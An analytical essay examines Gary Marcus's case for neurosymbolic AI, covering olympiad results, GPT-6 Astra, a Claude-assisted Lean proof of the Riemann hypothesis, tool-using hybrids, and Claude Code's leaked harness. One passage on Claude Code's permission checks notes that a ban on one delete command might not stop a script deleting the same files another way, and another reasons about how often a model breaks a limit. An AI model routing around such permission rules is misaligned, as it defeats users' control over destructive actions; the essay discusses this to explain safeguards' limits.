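### From the Olympiad to GPT-6 Astra

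In July 2025, experimental systems from Google DeepMind and OpenAI each solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school students. Each scored 35 points out of 42, enough for a gold medal. In *DeepMind and OpenAI achieve IMO Gold. What does it all mean?*, Marcus and Davis called this "awfully impressive". They accepted that it was significant progress over the best earlier model, which had averaged 13 points in an outside test on the same problems.

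Neither company had explained its methods, so Marcus and Davis saw little reason to assume that these would work on other kinds of problem. OpenAI described its system as an LLM that predicts the next token, but its proofs read like a nervous speaker's mutterings, and Marcus and Davis suspected that it was not a standard LLM. Epoch AI was also cautious in *We didn’t learn much from the IMO* (2025), arguing that the five solved problems were no harder than ones AI could already solve.

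They went further with Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, calling his prediction that AI would produce "world-class mathematicians" within a year "pure fantasy". Other experts were sceptical too. The mathematician Daniel Litt wrote at the time that an AI proof of the Riemann hypothesis was "obviously not" clearly on the horizon. Such a proof appeared sixteen months later, after Schmidt's year had run out, but "fantasy" was still much too strong a word for his prediction.

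The next two answers are by Marcus alone. When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, the ARC Prize organisation reported the model's results on ARC-AGI-3, a test in which a system must work out how unfamiliar, game-like environments behave. Astra scored 63%, and 99% with a different harness. While it worked, it kept notes in a symbolic shorthand on such things as the current level, the orientation of a hub, the lengths of the mechanisms and what the controls did.

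In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, Marcus (2026) found this "extraordinarily vindicating" after nearly a decade of campaigning for symbolic world models. He said nobody yet knew how robust the ability was, and called that "THE key question". He expected Astra to do best where a program can check the answer and to have many problems with open-ended real-world tasks.

The notes support Marcus's view that a system needs an explicit record of its situation to do well in a new one. But they may weaken his claim that developers must add symbol manipulation. If Astra learned to keep such notes through ordinary training, a neural network acquired the habit without anyone building it in. If OpenAI added special machinery for keeping them, Marcus was right about the remedy too. He acknowledged that he did not know how the system worked, so it was too early to claim that he was right about the remedy.

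Robustness is sensible to ask about, but Marcus gave no figure that would satisfy him. He mentioned a more definite test, a bet he made at the end of 2024 with the AI policy researcher Miles Brundage about whether AI could do ten tasks. As far as Marcus knew, no AI had yet done any of them.

### The Riemann hypothesis

On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers that had been open for more than 150 years. In *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with help of Claude!*, Marcus (2026) called the news "truly, genuinely amazing" but said people were misreading it. An exceptional mathematician had guided Claude for months, and as far as Marcus could tell, current AI could not have done it alone. The work also relied on Lean, a program that checks proofs,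 and mathlib, a library of more than two million lines of mathematics written for Lean, and few other fields have anything similar. He compared the result to Deep Blue's 1997 victory over the chess champion Garry Kasparov, which led to little outside chess.

Alpöge himself gives Claude more of the credit. In a statement quoted in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026), he says that he steered the work to the right starting point, by analogy with a simpler problem, but that "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line". Marcus is right that this was a collaboration, but it's harder to argue that Alpöge supplied the mathematics and Claude only the labour.

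A month earlier, in October, OpenAI had released 377 mathematical results, and most of them came from a single prompt, according to *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026), which draws on reporting by Quanta Magazine. These results show that models can find new proofs without months of expert steering, though they don't show that a model could have proved the Riemann hypothesis unaided.

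The Riemann proof is about 17 million lines of Lean code. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified it the day after the announcement. Two programs confirmed that the theorem it proves is the Riemann hypothesis as Mathlib already stated it, and several independently written checkers accepted the proof. Every step obeys the rules of logic, and the proof has far more steps than any chess game has moves.

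The finished proof doesn't show that Claude never breaks a rule, because Lean rejects any invalid steps Claude tries. A model could easily be excellent at finding proofs and still be unsafe to rely on to obey a limit. A search for a proof needs to succeed only once. If each attempt has a 1% chance of working and a checker throws out the failures, 500 independent attempts will almost certainly produce a proof. But a model has to obey a limit every time, and one that does so in 99.9% of its actions has a 63% chance of breaking the limit at least once in 1,000 actions.

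The checker's guarantee also covers only what it checks. Torres describes a paper in which Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen found that the Lean proof accompanying OpenAI's result on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow, does not correspond to the written proof. This supports Marcus's point that success in verifiable fields may not carry over to medicine or business, which have no equivalent of Lean to reject bad steps.

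But the proof weakens a stronger version of his case. In June 2025 Marcus wrote that LLMs are great on familiar problems and suspect on anything else, and he approvingly quoted an engineer who called them decent at solving problems that people had already solved. No training set contained a proof of the Riemann hypothesis. Lean only checks the steps it is given, and random attempts would never have come close to a valid proof of that length. Alpöge chose the direction, but Claude still had to come up with workable steps without a known proof to follow. A system that could only repeat its training examples would not have helped him much.

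Deep Blue is also a poor comparison. It could only play chess, while Claude is a general-purpose model that people also use to write software and run errands. Lean and mathlib are the specialised part. Marcus may still be right that Claude will be less dependable without them, but that is now a claim about how often Claude makes mistakes when nothing checks its work, which a theorem cannot settle.

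## What would a hybrid add, and does an LLM with tools already count as one?

In work on the Riemann hypothesis, Claude proposed steps and Lean rejected the invalid ones. Marcus wants AI systems to divide their work in roughly this way, with a neural network for jobs that are hard to write down as rules and a symbolic program for jobs where the rules must hold. Such a system can guarantee only what its symbolic part does, so it matters a lot which jobs that part is given.

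### What the symbolic part guarantees

Google DeepMind built AlphaGeometry to prove theorems in geometry. Its symbolic engine first applies fixed rules to the facts in the problem and derives every further fact it can. If the engine doesn't reach the theorem, a language model adds one new point to the diagram and the engine tries again.

Suppose the task is to prove that a triangle ABC with AB = AC has equal angles at B and C. Adding the midpoint D of side BC gives two triangles, ABD and ACD. Their three pairs of sides are equal, so they are congruent and the angles at B and C must be equal. The language model proposes D, and the engine deduces the remaining steps.

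A useless suggestion wastes time but can't make a proof invalid, because the engine carries out every deduction. According to *Solving olympiad geometry without human demonstrations*, AlphaGeometry came close to the average gold medallist on 30 problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad. But it received those problems already translated into formal statements. If a translation were wrong, the engine could produce a valid proof of the wrong theorem.

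With a code interpreter, the LLM translates a question in English into a Python program, ordinary software runs the program, and the LLM uses the output in its answer. Python will multiply numbers of any length correctly, but nothing guarantees that the program answers the question.

Robots have the same weak point. In *Neurosymbolic Embodied Agents* (2026), a model that processes images and text explores a scene and writes a symbolic description of it. A planner then considers only actions that are legal in the situation described. If the description puts a cup in the wrong cupboard, the plan will fail even though it follows every rule.

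### Davis and Aaronson's tests

Davis and Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist at the University of Texas at Austin, studied the translation step soon after OpenAI gave GPT-4 access to outside programs. For *Testing GPT-4 with Wolfram Alpha and Code Interpreter plug-ins* (2023), they wrote 105 science and mathematics problems and tested GPT-4 on them separately with a Python interpreter and with Wolfram Alpha, which does algebra and looks up scientific data.

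The tools helped, but GPT-4 often had "interface" failures, meaning it had trouble putting a problem into a form that would get a useful answer from them. On one problem, it used Python to estimate a tiny probability by random simulation, which works poorly because the simulated event would hardly ever occur. On another, it used a formula that ignores relativity where relativity mattered. Sometimes it got a calculation wrong by doing it itself instead of using the tool, which would have been more reliable.

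Other problems needed no calculation. In one, GPT-4 had to decide whether two people could each live 10 miles from Lake Michigan and 100 miles from each other. With either tool, it answered no, as if the lake were a single point.

A year later, Davis gave the same problems to o1-preview, an early reasoning model that OpenAI released without a code interpreter. The table shows the number of correct answers reported in Davis (2024), *Testing GPT-4-o1-preview on math and science problems*, and leaves out partial credit for GPT-4.

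| Problem set | GPT-4 with Wolfram Alpha | GPT-4 with Python | o1-preview |
|---|---|---|---|
| Numerical, arbitrary (32) | 6 | 10 | 24 |
| No calculation needed (53) | 28 | 31 | 48 |
| Numerical, of wider interest (20) | 13 | 12 | 18 |
| Total (105) | 47 | 53 | 90 |

The last column slightly overstates performance, since it appears to include two numerical answers that Davis said contained errors. The problems and answers had also been online for a year, though Davis doubted that this made much difference. Even so, better training improved results on these problems more than either tool had. The comparison doesn't show what a tool would have added to o1-preview.

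One of o1-preview's methods is interesting because it looks like symbol manipulation. Asked whether a route through three cities runs clockwise, the model recalled their longitudes (x) and latitudes (y) and worked out

½ [(x₁y₂ − x₂y₁) + (x₂y₃ − x₃y₂) + (x₃y₁ − x₁y₃)].

This gives the area of the triangle, with a minus sign if the route is clockwise. For Caracas, Amarillo and Quebec the result is about −580, so the route is clockwise. Davis could not tell whether the model had found this procedure in its training data or worked it out. He suggested, but did not run, a harder test with San Francisco, Tokyo and Perth, where the formula fails because the route crosses the edge of the map.

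Most of the remaining errors involved space. For example, o1-preview gave the same answers for an astronaut on the far side of the moon as for one on the near side, although the moon would block the far-side astronaut's view of the earth. A model of where things are would help here, but a calculator would not.

### What Marcus wants beyond a hybrid

In *The Next Decade in AI*, Marcus set out four steps: a hybrid architecture, large-scale knowledge (some of it abstract and causal), reasoning, and cognitive models. He has never argued that connecting a neural network to a symbolic program is enough. One of his test questions for GPT-2 shows how the four steps might fit together. He asked where someone's clothes are if they left them at the dry cleaner's yesterday and have not collected them, and GPT-2 answered "at my mom's house".

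Under Marcus's plan, a neural network could help turn the sentence into symbols. The system would record in a cognitive model where the clothes were left. It would also need to know that a dry cleaner keeps clothes until the customer returns, so that it could infer that they are still at the shop. Marcus's strongest claim in the paper was that systems without such models would "forever resemble GPT-2", getting some things right but never becoming dependable.

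There are many ways to build the first step. Belle and Marcus (2026), in *The Future Is Neuro-Symbolic*, describe several kinds of hybrid, including these:

- An LLM translates a question into logic, and a separate program solves it.
- A neural network supplies facts to a logic program. It might read two handwritten digits, for instance, and leave the program to add them.
- A system learns explicit rules from noisy examples.
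- Developers store facts in a knowledge graph, a network of links between named things, and combine it with neural networks.
- Developers train a neural network with an extra penalty for breaking a rule.

Belle, a computer scientist at the University of Edinburgh, and Marcus concede that with the last kind, knowledge put into training "may not be obeyed after training". One common penalty is −log p, where p is the probability that the network assigns to outputs that obey the rule. At p = 0.99 the penalty is only about 0.01, so training does little to remove the last 1% of violations. Training also applies the penalty only to the cases it covers. The network may break the rule less often, but it can still break it. If a rule must always hold, some program has to enforce it while the system is running.

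### The robot and the four blocks

In a study from Tufts University, Timothy Duggan, Pierrick Lorang, Hong Lu and Matthias Scheutz compared a hybrid on the Tower of Hanoi with two vision-language-action models, which are neural networks that turn images and instructions into a robot's movements. Marcus reports the results in *Even more good news for the future of neurosymbolic AI* (April 2026). With three blocks, the hybrid succeeded 95% of the time and the better network 34%. With four blocks, which the hybrid had not encountered, it succeeded 78% of the time, while both networks failed every time. The hybrid also used nearly 100 times less energy.

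A symbolic planner would cope with a fourth block. An earlier robot system, described in *Few-Shot Neuro-Symbolic Imitation Learning for Long-Horizon Planning and Acting* (2025), has a single rule for moves in the puzzle. A disk x₂ can go from x₃ to x₁ if nothing is on top of x₁ or x₂, x₂ is on x₃, and x₁ is larger than x₂. Since x₁, x₂ and x₃ are variables, the rule covers a new disk without further training.

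The networks' complete failure with four blocks is weaker evidence than it looks. Three blocks take at least 7 moves and four take 15. A network that completes 7 moves 34% of the time would complete 15 about 10% of the time if its error rate per move stayed the same. It would then fail all 20 attempts about one time in eight. The hybrid fell to 78%, below the 90% that the same calculation predicts, so something other than the rule for moves, perhaps its vision or its grip, got worse with four blocks.

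Marcus notes that the Tufts hybrid was "purpose-built", and he wants a general system that can work out for itself what each task requires. The study therefore shows the value of having the right rules for a known task, but it doesn't show how a general-purpose assistant would get them.

### o3, Grok 4 and Claude Code

Marcus believes the leading companies have already begun to follow his advice. In *How o3 and Grok 4 Accidentally Vindicated Neurosymbolic AI* (July 2025), he argues that a Python interpreter is a symbolic system, so an LLM that calls one is a hybrid. ChatGPT without Python filled a crossword grid with non-words such as "RCRCT", while o3 produced proper grids when it used code. At the launch of Grok 4, xAI showed results on Humanity's Last Exam, a hard set of exam questions. More computing power without tools brought diminishing returns, and adding tools raised scores sharply.

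The essay is also a reply to Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks. In 2018 Hinton compared hybrids to fitting an electric motor to a petrol engine instead of building an electric car, and said that recent progress had not come from "people putting programs inside". Companies now routinely put programs inside, which partly vindicates Marcus. But he admitted that the LLM still writes the code, and may write bad code for unfamiliar problems. He thought a general intelligence would need much closer integration than a "bolt-on".

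His next example was Claude Code, Anthropic's program for writing software with Claude. On 31 March 2026 Anthropic accidentally published the program's source code, about 500,000 lines, as Axios reported in *Anthropic leaked 500,000 lines of its own source code* (2026). In *The biggest advance in AI since the LLM*, Marcus pointed to a 3,167-line "kernel" called print.ts, with 486 branch points, and described it as pattern matching in the style of classical AI. He concluded that Claude Code is better "because it is neurosymbolic", not because of scaling.

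The file print.ts does not support this. *The Snake That Ate Itself*, the article Marcus linked to, says that the 3,167 lines are a single function. It handles interruptions, rate limits, logins, plugins and switching between models, among other things. The pattern matching described in the article is in a different file and searches users' messages for swear words as a sign of frustration. The name print.ts probably comes from "print", Anthropic's name for the option that runs Claude Code without its interactive screen. The file does more than handle output, but its other work is managing a session, not reasoning about the user's task.

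*Claude Code Exposed* (2026) and 0xlumos's *Inside Claude Code's Source Code* both place the central loop in another file, query.ts. The software sends Claude the conversation and a list of tools, and Claude replies with text or asks for a tool. If Claude asks for a tool, the software runs it, adds the result to the conversation, and repeats the cycle. A similar loop in *Understanding the Architecture of Coding Agents* (2026) has only 18 lines.

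Marcus could have made a better case from the permission checks. 0xlumos found that Claude Code compares each request with the user's rules before any tool runs. It breaks shell commands into their parts and checks each one. If a user has banned a certain delete command, the software will block it in the normal modes even if Claude's output calls for it. This is the kind of obedience that Marcus says LLMs can't provide by themselves. But someone still has to translate "don't delete my work" into symbols, and the software enforces the resulting rule as written, so a ban on one command might not stop a script that deletes the same files in another way.

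### How much does the harness add?

In a post on X, Marcus also cited the amount of conventional code, counting "53 symbolic tools, 500,000 lines of symbolic code". *Model-Native Computing Architecture* (2026) cites an estimate that only 1.6% of Claude Code's codebase is AI decision logic and the rest is harness. These figures are weak evidence of how much each part contributes, because the codebase does not include Claude's billions of weights.

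A better way to find out is to change the harness while keeping the model the same. Liu and Han (2026), in *What Does a Harness Buy?*, did this with seven models on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software problems with automatic tests. They compared Claude Code with OpenCode, another full-featured harness, and with mini-SWE-agent, which gives the model only a command line. They also repeated many runs to see how much the scores varied by chance. The table shows how many of the 45 hardest tasks each of three models solved.

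| Model | Claude Code | mini-SWE-agent | OpenCode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 10–11 | 13–15 | 11 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 23–24 | 20–21 | 27 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 36–37 | 37 | 38 |

Changing the model makes a far larger difference than changing the harness, and no harness is best for every model. On 391 other tasks, Opus 5.5 solved 95.1% in Claude Code and 93.1% with the bare command line. The harness mattered more for some models, such as Qwen3.8-27B, which did 8 to 9 points worse in OpenCode than in the other two.

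This is strong evidence against Marcus's explanation of why Claude Code is good, at least for the late-2026 versions that Liu and Han tested. Most of what he called symbolic code adds little to its success at programming. But even mini-SWE-agent lets a model run programs and read the results. Liu and Han did not test models without that ability, so Marcus may be right that it is essential. Their results also suggest that models have become much better at using tools since Davis and Aaronson's tests, because a model that often misused its tools could not solve 93% of these tasks through a command line.

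### Has the definition been stretched?

Many readers of the o3 essay thought that Marcus was taking credit for other people's success. In an online discussion titled *o3 and Grok 4 accidentally vindicate neurosymbolic AI*, one commenter called it "a surrender" and said that if a Python interpreter counts, AI companies have been "winning" since 2022. Other critics object to Marcus's statement that OpenAI began combining LLMs with code "quietly" in 2023, pointing out that the company announced Codex, a model that writes programs, in 2021.

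Marcus replies that he has wanted to combine the two approaches since *The Algebraic Mind*. In 2018 he described deep learning as "one tool among many", so the companies' use of tools doesn't contradict his position. In another post on X, he denied that he sees their harnesses as a failure. His reply is a good answer to anyone who thinks he wanted to abandon neural networks.

It doesn't fully answer the charge about the definition. In *AlphaProof, AlphaGeometry, ChatGPT, and why the future of AI is neurosymbolic*, Marcus (2024) presented neurosymbolic AI as what would come after chatbots and predicted that generative AI would "soon flame out". A year later, a chatbot that could run Python counted as neurosymbolic AI.

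Marcus relies on François Chollet, the AI researcher behind the ARC tests, for his broader definition. Chollet wrote that an LLM with a code interpreter is "obviously" neurosymbolic and that such definitions are "universally accepted". But Belle and Marcus say in a footnote that it is debatable whether a Python interpreter counts in the same way as a SAT solver. A SAT solver takes a set of logical conditions and, given enough time, either finds values that satisfy all of them or establishes that none exist. Python does no logical inference of its own, so it will run a program that puts a large disk on a small one unless the program includes a check.

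The o3 essay broadens the idea of a hybrid further by listing training data generated with symbolic rules among modern models' borrowings from classical AI. Li and colleagues trained their Othello network on games that a program had generated from the rules. If that made the network a hybrid, its success would count as evidence for Marcus's view, even though it runs no symbolic program when it predicts a move. The claim that adding symbol manipulation is the remedy can be tested only if it means adding something to the running system.

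### The bitter lesson

Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning, objects to the whole approach. In his 2019 essay "The Bitter Lesson", he argued that over 70 years, general methods that exploit growing computing power had beaten methods that build in human knowledge. He still holds this view, and Scientific American quotes him as saying that adding a symbolic, "more manually crafted element is probably a mistake". It also reports that Yann LeCun, another pioneer of neural networks, called neurosymbolic approaches "incompatible" with neural-network learning. LeCun's claim seems too strong, since Belle and Marcus describe systems in which a logic program shapes how a network learns.

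Marcus replied to Sutton in 2020 that Sutton's examples came from closed-ended tasks such as Go and speech recognition, whereas common sense is open-ended. Winning at Go is very different from improvising an air filter to save the crew of Apollo 13. His reply was reasonable at the time, but general learning has since done well on open-ended tasks too. Current LLMs can answer the question about the dry cleaner without anyone having to write down for them what dry cleaners do.

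Code interpreters are also mostly consistent with Sutton's lesson. Python contains no knowledge of chess, medicine or dry cleaning, and it gives a model a general way to use more computation, which is what Sutton recommends. AlphaGeometry's rules are built-in knowledge, but geometry needs only a small set of them, and they never change.

The two men disagree most about the second of Marcus's four steps, large-scale knowledge. Belle and Marcus still think that ideas from Cyc, a project that spent decades writing down common sense in logical form, could help make generative models trustworthy. The successful hybrids that Marcus cites give this view little support, because AlphaGeometry, Claude Code and the Tufts robot all work without a large hand-written store of common sense.
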